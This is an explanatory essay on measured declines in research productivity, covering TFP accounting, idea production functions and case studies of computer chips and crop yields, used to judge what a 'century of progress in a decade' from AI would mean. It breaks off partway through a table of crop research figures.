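# Falling research productivity and what counts as a century of progress

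## What a century of progress in a decade claims

Economists who study innovation break economic growth into the amount of research a society does and the progress each unit of research yields. In the United States, the amount of research has grown many times over since the 1930s, but the economy's productivity has grown no faster than it did then, so each unit of research yields much less than it used to. Economists have argued about the causes of this decline since the 1990s. The decline now also matters to a debate about artificial intelligence, because some writers expect AI systems to take over much of the work of research and compress a century of scientific and technological progress into ten years. The size of that change would depend on which pace of progress counts as normal, which is hard to determine when the yield of research is falling.

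In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) define a century of progress as everything science and technology would achieve by 2125 if progress continued at roughly the pace of the last hundred years. The two are researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, and others have taken up their formulation. They think it more likely than not that all of this progress will arrive within a single decade, beginning soon after AI systems can together do as much research as all human researchers, whenever that happens. Their main argument compares growth rates. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the cognitive work AI systems can do grows more than 500 times faster. Once AI's share of research rivals the human share, the total would grow at close to the AI rate.

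MacAskill and Moorhouse use "technological progress" to mean new technologies, feats of engineering, scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. To convey the scale, they replay the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The first atomic test then follows the discovery of nuclear fission by about 200 days, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made a narrower prediction, that AI will let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. His baseline is what human biologists would have achieved in the coming decades, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse use the pace of the past century.

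### Rates, amounts and compounding

"Ten times faster" describes a rate, or progress per year, while "a century's worth" describes an amount, or the total progress over some period. Converting one to the other requires the baseline rate, which is the pace that the speed-up multiplies.

The size of a tenfold acceleration depends on the baseline. Gurobi, which sells software for solving large planning and scheduling problems, tests each new release on the same machine and the same set of problems. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, collects the results. The releases of 2022 to 2025 brought speed gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%. If AI made progress ten times faster than in 2025, the next release would gain 6%, less than half the gain of 2024. Ten times the four-year average would roughly double the software's speed every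 year. Even that could be a return to an earlier pace, since METR cites a 2013 finding by Grace that some algorithms of this kind had been doubling in speed yearly without help from AI.

Growth at a steady percentage compounds, because each year's gain applies to everything gained before. Over a century, growth of 1% a year multiplies the starting level by 2.7 (1.01 to the power of 100), while growth of 2% a year multiplies it by 7.2. A dispute between 1% and 2% matters so much here because doubling the yearly rate much more than doubles the century's total.

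Because growth compounds, fitting a century of growth into a decade requires slightly more than ten times the annual rate. The economy would have to grow by 10.5% a year to match a century of 1% growth, and by 21.9% a year to match a century of 2% growth. Ten years of 20% growth would increase output 6.2-fold, compared with 7.2-fold for a century at 2%.

### Putting a number on progress

The percentages usually refer to growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the standard economy-wide stand-in for technological progress. TFP is output divided by the combined amount of labour and capital used to produce it. A bakery that bakes more bread with the same staff, hours and ovens has raised its TFP. For the whole economy, statisticians calculate TFP growth as the output growth that remains after subtracting the growth in labour and capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Total factor productivity,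 2025* (2026), reported that output in the US private nonfarm sector grew by 2.6% in 2025 while labour and capital together grew by 1.7%, leaving TFP growth of 0.8% (the figures are rounded). Technology is only part of this remainder, which also includes improvements in efficiency, the advantages of larger scale and the movement of resources from one use to another, according to the Bureau's *Technical notes*.

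If we measure progress by TFP, we can calculate the size of the claim for different baseline rates. The first two rates below are official figures for the US private nonfarm sector, and the third is the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse assume.

| Baseline growth in TFP | Rise over a century | Yearly growth needed to fit that rise into ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% a year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2007–19) | 1.8-fold | 6.2% |
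| 1.0% a year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2019–25) | 2.7-fold | 10.5% |
| 1.25% a year (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 3.5-fold | 13.2% |
| 2.0% a year (for illustration) | 7.2-fold | 21.9% |

Two people can agree that AI will bring a century of progress in a decade but disagree about how fast productivity normally grows. If one takes the 2007–19 rate as normal and the other takes 2% a year, the productivity levels they predict for the end of the decade differ fourfold.

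TFP is still an awkward fit for the claim. MacAskill and Moorhouse list quantum theory, Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the spread of universal human rights among the last century's achievements, and these affect productivity statistics late and indirectly, if at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that overall progress is an average over fields, so a decade with no advance in medicine or high-energy physics could still hold a century's worth if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology moved fast enough. Whether it did would depend on how much each field counts, and productivity statistics give weight to what people buy, so pure mathematics would hardly register. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that a sector that becomes much more productive can also shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, and its later gains then add less to the total.

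### Steady progress from a growing workforce

Research effort is the amount of research a society does in a year. A headcount of scientists and engineers is a rough measure of it. Economists prefer to divide a country's spending on research and development by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire.

Suppose 100 researchers work on batteries and raise the energy a battery can hold by 2% a year. The field doubles its staff every decade, but the yearly gain stays at 2%. After fifty years, it takes 3,200 people to produce the same percentage gain that 100 once did, so each contributes one thirty-second as much as one of the original researchers. Batteries have improved steadily throughout, so the decline in research productivity is visible only when the gains are compared with the number of researchers.

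To keep progressing at 2% a year for another century on the same pattern, the field must double its staff ten more times, from 3,200 researchers to about 3.3 million. Progress "at the same rate as before" therefore requires a thousandfold expansion in this field, although the phrase sounds as if it describes what happens when nobody does anything unusual. If hiring stops and whatever made the work harder carries on, progress slows.

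The real numbers are less extreme but follow the same pattern. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimated that US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth fell somewhat. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by research effort, must therefore have dropped steeply. The baseline in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model assumes that the number of researchers keeps rising by 4% a year, or fifty-fold over a century.

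Some economists dispute that research has become less productive. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists the main objections: that ideas are getting easier to produce, that the measurements are flawed, or that new technologies have become less disruptive while researchers remain as efficient as ever. Other economists have criticised each of these objections.

### Four candidate baselines

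Four different paces could serve as the thing that AI multiplies.

- The twentieth-century rate is the average yearly pace of progress over roughly the last hundred years.
- The recent rate is the average pace of the last decade or two, which gives a smaller result from the same multiple if progress has slowed.
- The per-researcher rate is progress per unit of research effort, so that a tenfold speed-up means ten times as much progress from the same amount of research.
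- The path without AI is the progress people would make over the coming century if AI did not substitute for researchers, including any slowdown that would come once the research workforce stopped growing so fast.

In the battery field, the century-long average and the recent average are both 2% a year, so "ten times faster" than either means 20% a year. But if the field was about to run out of recruits and would have slowed to an average of 1%, ten times faster than that means 10% a year. The per-researcher rate depends most on the date chosen. With today's staff, ten times what each researcher achieves today is again 20% a year, but ten times what each founder achieved is 640%, which is surely not what anyone has in mind.

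### Who needs the choice settled

Forecasters need a fixed baseline because a forecast that nobody can score is of little use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in August 2025, experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, put the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029 at 8–20%. Effective compute is raw computing power adjusted for improvements in the algorithms that use it. To score this forecast in 2029, someone must have chosen the years that supply the original growth rate before the result was known.

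METR looked for signs that AI had already sped up discovery by plotting public records of discoveries and checking for a change of slope around January 2026. Reports of security flaws in software had risen sharply. Maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Seven measures of progress in algorithms, including Gurobi's, showed no clear acceleration. Mathematics was harder to judge. Solutions to the problems that Paul Erdős left behind have become more frequent, but METR had difficulty constructing a reliable historical baseline, and part of the increase dates from 2024 and has no good explanation. A list of 100 problems kept by the mathematician Ben Green has a cleaner record, with 13 dated solutions between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the eight months or so after Green's last revision, three more were solved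 wholly or in part. That is more than twice the usual pace, but three problems are far too few to support a firm conclusion.

A forecaster must also choose what to count. According to figures in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not, but the range of topics that science covers narrows by nearly 5% as AI use spreads. The difference in output may partly reflect which scientists take up AI. Even if AI use caused the whole difference, publishing three times as many papers would not be evidence that progress had tripled.

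AI developers face this question when they set thresholds, the levels of capability at which they commit to extra safeguards. A developer that ties a safeguard to AI multiplying the pace of its own research has to specify which pace it means, and over which years. It also has to distinguish each researcher's output from the field's progress. Anthropic's staff judged that its Claude Mythos Preview model made them roughly four times as productive, a figure that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats as probably too high. Even if the figure is right, it measures output per researcher, and progress would speed up by less because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse conservatively estimate that a hundredfold increase in research effort within a year speeds up research only about thirtyfold. On the same assumption, a fourfold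 gain for every researcher would speed up progress a little less than threefold. A threshold of "three times faster" would then be crossed if it referred to output per researcher, but not if it referred to the field's progress.

Governments would find this pace difficult because their own procedures do not speed up. Treaties take years to negotiate, terms of office have fixed lengths, and the US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. A state that expects productivity to rise 1.8-fold in a decade can perhaps manage by hiring more regulators and shortening its consultations, but one that expects a sevenfold rise would need to settle much of its response beforehand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that governments and others agree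 in advance on a "trigger point" for the start of the fast period, such as when AI has automated half of the labour of machine learning researchers. Because this trigger is defined by a share of work, it needs no baseline rate of progress. Governments could use it to decide when to start acting, but not to predict how fast events would then move.

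## Research productivity and how it is measured

Bloom and colleagues calculate research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology, or of the economy's TFP, by the research effort behind it. The result depends heavily on how they measure growth and research effort.

Bloom and colleagues measure progress as a percentage because growth theorists, who can't observe ideas directly, define one idea as whatever raises productivity by a given percentage. By this definition, a steady flow of ideas produces steady exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their study. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object that ordinary readers take "idea" to mean something else, and that measuring progress in a different unit can reverse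 the result for a technology such as the computer chip.

### Turning budgets into researchers

The available figures on research mostly measure spending. Bloom and colleagues convert this spending into a number of researchers by dividing it by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. If that income is $100,000, a budget of $10 million counts as 100 "effective researchers".

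Dividing a research budget by researchers' wages, rather than adjusting it for consumer prices, keeps rising pay from looking like falling research productivity. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers for seventy years, and their work raises the economy's productivity by the same percentage every year. Wages rise faster than consumer prices as the economy grows richer. If the gap is 2% a year, the laboratory's inflation-adjusted budget quadruples over the seventy years, although the number of researchers stays the same. Dividing the growth rate by that budget would make research productivity appear to fall by three quarters, when researchers had only become better paid. Dividing the budget by the wage gives 100 researchers in every year, so measured research productivity stays constant.

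The same reasoning holds in models where research uses equipment and materials as well as labour. Suppose each dollar of research adds a fixed amount to the level of technology. That amount becomes a smaller percentage as technology advances, so steady percentage growth requires spending to rise in step with technology. Wages rise at the same rate, so spending divided by the wage stays level. If research productivity really is constant, a wage-adjusted measure of it therefore stays flat, whereas a price-adjusted measure falls.

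Dividing by a wage also allows for differences in talent. If a field hires its best people first and pays later recruits less, each later recruit counts as less than one effective researcher. The lower talent of later recruits then appears as a smaller rise in research effort, not as a fall in research productivity.

Dividing research spending by the average graduate's wage could still exaggerate both the growth in research effort and the fall in research productivity. As more people attend college, the average graduate may become less able, and the average graduate's pay would then rise more slowly than the pay of someone of fixed ability. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with GDP per person in place of the graduate wage and found similar results. In their 2020 article, they also checked the measure more directly, using census data on manufacturing firms. Research productivity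 in those firms fell by 7.8% a year when they divided spending by the wage, and by 6.0% a year, still a large decline, when they counted scientists.

### Can a constant number of researchers sustain growth?

The hypothesis they test is a short equation:

growth rate of A = α · S

A is the level of technology, S is the number of effective researchers and α is research productivity. The hypothesis is that α never changes. If so, a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth.

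The economist Paul Romer built this relationship into a 1990 model in which growth comes from inventing new kinds of product, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt used a similar one in 1992. According to Bloom and colleagues, the overwhelming majority of growth papers in the decade before 2017 also assumed that research productivity, α, is constant. Part of the assumption's appeal is its implication that a subsidy that permanently doubles the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate.

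Charles Jones, who co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, raised the standard objection to a fixed α in 1995. Growth in American GDP per person has been fairly stable since 1870, while research effort has grown enormously. If α were fixed, a 23-fold rise in effort would have lifted TFP growth from, say, 1.5% a year to about 35%, which did not happen.

### The American record since the 1930s

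To put figures on Jones's objection, Bloom and colleagues compare average TFP growth in each decade with that decade's research effort. From 1950 they use the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series for private business, adding back the contribution of research and other intellectual property. For the 1930s and 1940s they use estimates by the economic historian Robert Gordon. For research spending, they use the national accounts' figures for investment in "intellectual property products". These are mostly research and development, but also include software, books, music and films, so growth in those industries raises measured research effort.

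Research productivity, the ratio of TFP growth to research effort, fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 5.1% a year. Research effort grew 23-fold, which would have reduced research productivity by the same factor even if TFP growth had held steady. Slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8 (41 divided by 23).

Research productivity fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s, but the decline was uneven. Productivity rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered by more than research effort increased. Between the 1980s and the 2000s it fell by a factor of 1.7, entirely because research effort rose.

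Bloom and colleagues gave the same factor of 41 in slides from March 2018. They concluded then, and again in the 2020 article, that at the measured rate of decline the United States must double its research effort about every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same pace.

The reliability of the result depends on total factor productivity (TFP), which Guzey and colleagues call a terrible measure of innovation. Bloom and colleagues accept that TFP can also change without any new idea, when labour and capital move between firms. Official figures may also miss real progress. *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020), a Conversable Economist blog post about the article, mentions free internet services as one gain that GDP may not capture.

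Such errors would have to be very large and keep growing to overturn the result. If statisticians missed half of TFP growth in the 2000s and none in the 1930s, research productivity would still have fallen about 20-fold. Missing the same amount in every decade would not explain why growth failed to rise with research effort. In the 2020 article, Bloom and colleagues point out that the research inputs they measure typically double every 10 to 15 years, so true growth rates would have had to double just as often to keep research productivity constant. This is a strong reply to the idea that statisticians have undercounted progress, but a weaker one to the objection that TFP measures the wrong thing, since a better measure of innovation might not resemble TFP at all.

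Measured research effort also leaves out research in other countries and discoveries that spill over from one field to another, both of which benefit American productivity. This outside help raises measured research productivity because it adds to growth without adding to measured effort. It would therefore distort the trend only if it had grown much more slowly or much faster than measured effort.

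### The idea production function

The equation with a fixed α fails because it leaves no room for research to become harder. A more general idea production function, the equation that gives the rate of progress from research effort and the existing level of technology, adds two exponents:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, which economists measure by TFP when they study a whole economy.
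- S is research effort, in effective researchers.
- λ (lambda) sets how much extra progress comes from extra researchers working at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At λ = 3/4, they make only 1.7 times as much, because they partly duplicate one another's work. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".
- β (beta) sets how quickly research becomes harder as technology advances. The minus sign means that a higher A lowers the growth that the same researchers can achieve, as if earlier researchers had fished out the easiest ideas.
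- α is now only a constant that converts researchers into growth. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by S, so it can fall while α stays fixed.

With λ = 1 and β = 0, this becomes Romer's equation. Jones, Samuel Kortum and Paul Segerstrom developed models with a positive β in the 1990s, and Bloom and colleagues find these models broadly consistent with their evidence.

If λ is 1, β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology improves. American research productivity fell by about 5.1% a year while TFP grew by about 1.5% a year, so β is about 3.4. If TFP doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes 2^3.4, or about 10.6, times as many researchers. This multiple is sensitive to the TFP growth rate. If TFP had grown by 1.65% a year, β would be 3.1 and the multiple would be 8.6.

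β measures how much research productivity falls for each unit of technological progress, so a high β does not mean that research productivity has fallen quickly. Research productivity in computer chips has fallen faster than in the economy as a whole, yet β for chips is only 0.2, because chips have improved much faster.

Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 in their main calculations, partly because dividing spending by wages already allows for less talented recruits, which is part of what λ would otherwise capture. Economists also disagree on its value, and some have considered a λ above 1, since researchers can help one another. When Bloom and colleagues checked their results with λ at 3/4, the estimated fall in economy-wide research productivity between 1930 and 2015 was 4.1% a year instead of 5.3%, and the implied β was about 2.6.

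| λ | β | Progress after doubling researchers at once | Researchers needed for the same pace after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 2 times | 10.6 times |
| 1 | 3.1 | 2 times | 8.6 times |
| 3/4 | 2.6 | 1.7 times | about 11 times |

Lowering λ to 3/4 hardly changes the research effort needed to keep pace. Ideas then become harder to find at a slower rate, but each additional researcher also contributes less, and the two changes nearly cancel. Bloom and colleagues likewise note in their 2018 slides that the doubling time does not depend on λ.

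λ matters much more when research effort surges suddenly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that duplication may be worse when effort doubles within a year than when it doubles over decades, so an estimate of λ from the historical record could overstate the progress from a rapid expansion. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a hundredfold rise in research effort speeds up progress thirtyfold, which is roughly equivalent to setting λ at 3/4.

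### What steady growth requires

The equation also shows how fast research effort must grow to keep technology improving at a constant percentage. If the left-hand side is constant, the right-hand side must be too, and α is already fixed. So any increase in S^λ has to cancel the decrease in A^(−β). When S grows at a steady rate, S^λ grows at λ times that rate. When A grows at a steady rate, A^(−β) shrinks at β times that rate. Setting the two equal and dividing by β gives

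growth rate of A = λ · (growth rate of S) / β

In what economists call the steady state, an economy's growth rate depends on how fast its number of researchers grows, not on how many it has. A country with a million researchers and a country with ten million therefore grow equally fast if their research workforces expand at the same rate.

Permanently doubling the number of researchers therefore raises growth only temporarily, unlike in Romer's model. With λ = 1, the growth rate doubles at first, but faster technological progress makes research harder sooner, and growth drifts back to its old rate. With β = 3.4, TFP ends up permanently about 23% higher than it would otherwise have been.

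If research effort stops growing, progress slows but does not stop. The equation implies that, with β at 3.4, an economy's growth rate of 1.5% a year would halve in about twenty years and fall to a quarter of its starting value in about sixty. The same number of equally able researchers would take longer to achieve each further percentage gain. Keeping growth at 1.5% for a century would require about 160 times as many researchers at the end as at the beginning.

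With these values, research effort has to grow by 5.1% a year to sustain TFP growth of 1.5%. Effort actually grew by 4.3% a year between the 1930s and the 2000s, which would support long-run growth of only about 1.3%, so the equation is consistent with the slowdown in the data. Research employment has grown more slowly in recent decades. According to the slides by Bloom and colleagues, the number of American researchers grew by 3.2% a year between 1981 and 2002 and by 2.1% a year between 2002 and 2014. In Japan, growth fell from 3.3% to 0.5% a year. If American effort kept growing at 2.1%, the formula would eventually give TFP growth of about 0.6%. This estimate is rough at best, because headcounts differ from wage-adjusted effort and the United States also draws on research done elsewhere.

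### Researchers spread over more products

Several economists replied to Jones in the late 1990s that figures for the whole economy could make research productivity appear to fall when it had not. Suppose 100 researchers work on ten products, ten to each, and improve every product by 2% a year. The economy then grows until 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, still ten to each, and every product still improves by 2% a year. Dividing the growth rate by the total number of researchers shows a tenfold fall in research productivity, even though each team is as productive as before.

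Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young and Howitt all developed versions of this argument. In these models, a larger economy supports more kinds of product, and research spreads across them as the economy grows. A permanent research subsidy can still raise growth permanently, because it puts more researchers on each product. The argument has some empirical support. Bloom and colleagues cite work by Peretto reporting that the number of products tends to rise with population, over time and across countries.

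In product-variety models, products multiply as the economy grows, so the share of the economy devoted to research may be a better measure of effort than the number of researchers. Conversable Economist observes that American R&D spending has stayed near 2.5% of GDP for several decades. A flat share alongside fairly steady growth is what these models would predict.

Totals for the whole economy cannot show whether research productivity is falling, because they do not show how many researchers work on each product. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured research productivity for individual technologies, dividing the improvement in each product by the research effort spent on it. These measurements would have stayed flat if only the number of products had changed, but they fell for computer chips, most of the crops studied and most of the measures of medical research.

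The variety argument could still hold if a single technology is too broad a unit. Corn research covers many kinds of seed, and more firms may now be working on each technology, so that each firm has no more researchers than before. To test this, Bloom and colleagues used Compustat, a database of American listed companies, to compare each firm's research effort with the growth of its sales, market value, employment or revenue per worker, decade by decade from 1980. For the 469 firms whose sales they could follow over three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2. Averaged over all their samples, research productivity fell by about 9% a year. It was roughly constant in fewer than 5% of firms, and it rose in 12% to 22%, depending on how many decades the comparison covered.

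These firm-level figures are less reliable than the aggregate ones. Sales can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to research, and the main sample leaves out decades in which a firm shrank. Replacing every growth rate below 1% with 1% keeps many of those firms in the sample, and research productivity over three decades still falls by 10.3% a year. A harder problem is that companies often join the stock market while they are growing unusually fast and slow down afterwards, so the 9% is probably too high. The firm-level studies in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* found a smaller decline of 5.2% a year in one set of firms, close to the rate for the American economy as a whole. In China the decline was steeper, as the average listed firm expanded its research effort by 21.9% a year between 2001 and 2019.

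Measurements of existing products don't show whether new fields appear often enough to make up for the decline in old ones. Guzey and colleagues point out that an economist working a century or two ago would have studied mechanical gears or vacuum tubes, and could have found diminishing returns there without learning anything about the transistors to come. They quote Nicholas Bloom himself saying that individual areas will obviously slow down and that the question is whether enough new ones arrive to offset this. The case studies do answer the argument that research has merely spread over more products, so Guzey and colleagues go too far in concluding that they are irrelevant to the general question. But only figures for the whole economy can show whether new fields make up for old ones, and there the argument again relies on TFP.

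If growth came entirely from new products, Romer's hypothesis would still imply that a constant number of researchers could sustain it, and the economy-wide figures rule that out. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that one remaining possibility is that all of the increase in research effort went into improving existing products, where returns are falling, while a constant number of researchers invented new products at an undiminished rate. They think this is unlikely because, as the population grew, every additional researcher would have had to go into the work with falling returns rather than the work with steady returns.

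## Computer chips and crop yields

Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity for individual technologies, including computer chips and field crops, both of which have long records of progress and research spending. Their chip data run from 1971 to 2014, and their data for four American crops from 1969 to 2009.

### The effort behind Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are tiny switches, and a chip with more of them can do more work at once. Doubling every two years means growing 41% a year, or 35% in the continuously compounded rates that economists use. Bloom and colleagues use 35% as the output of chip research in every year of their study because transistor counts grew at a nearly constant rate for almost half a century. If Moore's law had slowed by the end of the period, research productivity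 would have fallen by more than they estimate.

Since transistor counts grew at a constant rate, the result depends entirely on how Bloom and colleagues measure research effort. They added up R&D spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment around the world, including Intel, Samsung, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, and divided the total by the graduate wage. Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year, halving every 10.3 years. If researchers had remained as productive as they were in 1971, transistor counts would have been doubling about every forty days by 2014.

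Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the 43 years, so each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. Bloom and colleagues think firms kept hiring because almost every industry uses chips, and demand for better ones grew fast enough to justify the declining return on each researcher. So research productivity in chips fell quickly partly because the industry chose to expand research so quickly.

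### Which research to count

Chip companies do not spend their whole research budget on fitting more transistors onto a chip. Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate the share that counts. Their narrow measure multiplies each firm's R&D by the share of its patents that fall in the semiconductor class. Intel's share was 75% in 1970 and 8% in 2010. Their broad measure counts all research by specialists such as Intel and applies the patent share only to conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. Some versions also halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that make memory chips or chips for cars and televisions, since much of their semiconductor work may have little to do with processors.

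| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 10.3 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 14.5 |
| Narrow, conglomerates and newer firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 12.3 |
| Broad, conglomerates and newer firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 9.1 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 5.1 |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 5.1 |

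The industry-wide estimates differ by a factor of three, and the headline figure changed while the study was in progress. Marginal Revolution's *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation* (2016) quoted an early draft in which effort had risen 25-fold since 1970. Either an 8-fold or a 26-fold fall in research productivity would imply that a constant number of researchers could not have kept Moore's law going.

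The figure for Intel is the least informative, although Intel led the industry for decades. Intel was a young company in 1971, and Bloom and colleagues estimate that it did 0.4% of the industry's research. As the company grew, its research budget grew enormously, and it took over work that other firms had once done. Tracing today's leading firms back to their early years will exaggerate the growth in research effort, because it leaves out the firms that led at the time.

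The blog Nintil reworked the same spreadsheet to check whether Intel accounted for the industry-wide result. Intel's R&D spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD's rose only 2.4-fold. Yet from 2016 to 2020, scores on a standard speed test rose about sixfold for AMD's chips and 1.5-fold for Intel's. Intel may therefore have become worse at finding ideas, rather than ideas becoming harder to find. But Nintil concedes that AMD may have benefited from knowledge that Intel had paid for. AMD also no longer makes its own chips.

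Many firms now design chips and leave manufacturing to others, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). Research on design differs from research on packing transistors closer together, so Nintil dropped the designers and counted only TSMC and the equipment makers. Their research effort still rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015, whether the spending is divided by wages or by consumer prices. Nintil takes this to confirm the narrow estimate, which is also 8-fold. However, the narrow estimate covers 43 years rather than 20, so effort in Nintil's group grew about twice as fast, at roughly 10% a year. Some of that is probably the Intel problem again, since TSMC was also a young, fast-growing company at the start.

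Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete records could exaggerate the growth in research effort if they missed more research in the early years than in later ones. For this to explain the whole 18-fold rise, the 1971 total would have to omit about 94% of the relevant research and the 2014 total none. If the 1971 total omitted half, effort would have risen 9-fold and research productivity would still have fallen steeply, by 5.1% a year. Company accounts also exclude work in universities and government laboratories. If these did a larger share of chip research in the 1970s than later, as seems possible, 18-fold is somewhat too high. Gaps in recent years make the estimate too low. Nintil, for example, left out Apple, which designs its own processors, because its chip research is hard to separate from the rest of its R&D.

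Guzey and colleagues tested how many assumptions it would take to make the decline disappear. They start with the narrow measure, which reduces the 18-fold rise in effort to 8-fold. Semiconductor patents now also cover solar cells, sensors and other products, so they suppose that only half of the remaining research concerns transistor density, which leaves a 4-fold rise. Next they suppose that the most talented people moved into software, so the typical chip researcher slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability and now has a quarter as many ideas. That cancels the rest of the rise. Finally, they suppose that ageing firms make researchers half as effective, which means adjusted effort has fallen. They describe the exercise as hypothetical and think it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant.

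The first two assumptions correct the measure of effort, which has still risen fourfold after both corrections. The last two explain why researchers achieve less. If chip companies became slow and bureaucratic, research productivity in the industry did fall, but not because of a shortage of ideas. The assumption about talent also overlaps with the wage adjustment, which already allows for less able recruits if firms pay them less.

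The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) also measures output by TFP growth in the semiconductor industry instead of transistor counts, and compares it with research effort five years earlier. In place of the graduate wage, it uses either a wage that rises one percentage point a year faster or GDP per person. Between 1975 and 2011, research productivity fell by 4.6% a year with the faster-rising wage and 4.4% with GDP per person. With transistor counts, the declines are 5.8% and 5.6%, so the choice of output measure changes the rate of decline by only about one percentage point a year.

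*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for estimating how research effort turns into progress, raises an objection that more careful accounting cannot settle. Steady growth alongside rising effort could mean that each doubling took more researchers than the last, or that the additional researchers contributed almost nothing. In the second case, the 1971 workforce could have kept Moore's law going and most of the later hiring was wasteful. Bloom and colleagues assume that more research brings more progress, but the survey points out that their data do not establish this. Any reasons to believe it have to come from elsewhere. For chips, one such reason is that dozens of competing companies kept paying for the research for over four decades, which would be strange if it had achieved little.

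### Chips since 2014

If research productivity had kept falling at 6.8% a year after 2014, doubling transistor counts every two years would require about 2.3 times as many researchers in 2026 as in 2014, or roughly 40 times as many as in 1971. Whether the industry has kept up that rate of doubling depends on which version of Moore's law is meant.

The cost of a transistor may have stopped falling at about the time the series ends. In 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, the chief executive of the chip company MonolithIC, noted that the cost of 100 million gates (the small circuits that transistors form) had stopped declining. TechSpot's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years* reports that Milind Shah, Google's head of chip packaging, later supported the claim that Moore's law ended that year, though executives at AMD and Intel disagree. An industry analysis, TechInsights' *Moore's Law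 is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, also holds that smaller transistors no longer lower costs, but that smaller transistors and new materials now make chips more valuable. Measured by cost, progress after 2014 would therefore be very small despite a large research effort, and research productivity would have collapsed.

Kressel's OECD essay *The end of Moore's Law?* accepts that transistors are approaching the physical limits of shrinking, but argues that computing systems keep getting more powerful. The 2023 edition of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review described Moore's law as "now ending", and the 2026 edition expects further improvement to come from design, materials and ways of integrating components. As progress shifts towards these, transistor counts capture less of what chip researchers achieve, so a series based on them will understate research productivity. However, Nintil found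 in 2020 that transistor counts were the only measure still growing exponentially, so they were probably the most favourable choice for the decades up to then.

Research effort on chips has also become harder to measure since 2014. Google employs a head of chip packaging and Apple designs its own processors, but both spend most of their research money on other things. An up-to-date total would need an estimate of how much of their budgets goes to chips. Bloom and colleagues' patent shares could provide one, but companies patent some kinds of research more than others, so the estimate would be rougher than it was for the specialised firms of the 1970s.

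### Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat

For crops, Bloom and colleagues measure progress by the national average yield, the bushels or pounds that American farmers harvest per acre planted. Bad weather and pests reduce yields sharply in some years, and good years do not raise them by as much. To keep these swings out of the results, the researchers smooth the series and take the average growth rate over the following five years. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year.

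They measure effort as government and company spending on raising each crop's yield, again divided by the wage. One version counts only research on seeds, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification, including work to make plants resist insects or tolerate herbicides. A broader version adds research on protecting crops, such as developing new pesticides and herbicides. Neither version includes research on machinery, farm management or what happens after harvest.

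| Crop | Rise in effort, seeds only | Research productivity, seeds only | Rise in effort, with crop protection | Research productivity, with crop protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23.0-fold | 52.2-fold fall (9.9% a year) | 5.3-fold | 12.0-fold fall (6.2% a year) |
| Soybeans | 23.4-fold | 18.7-fold fall (7.3% a year) | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold fall (4.4% a year) |
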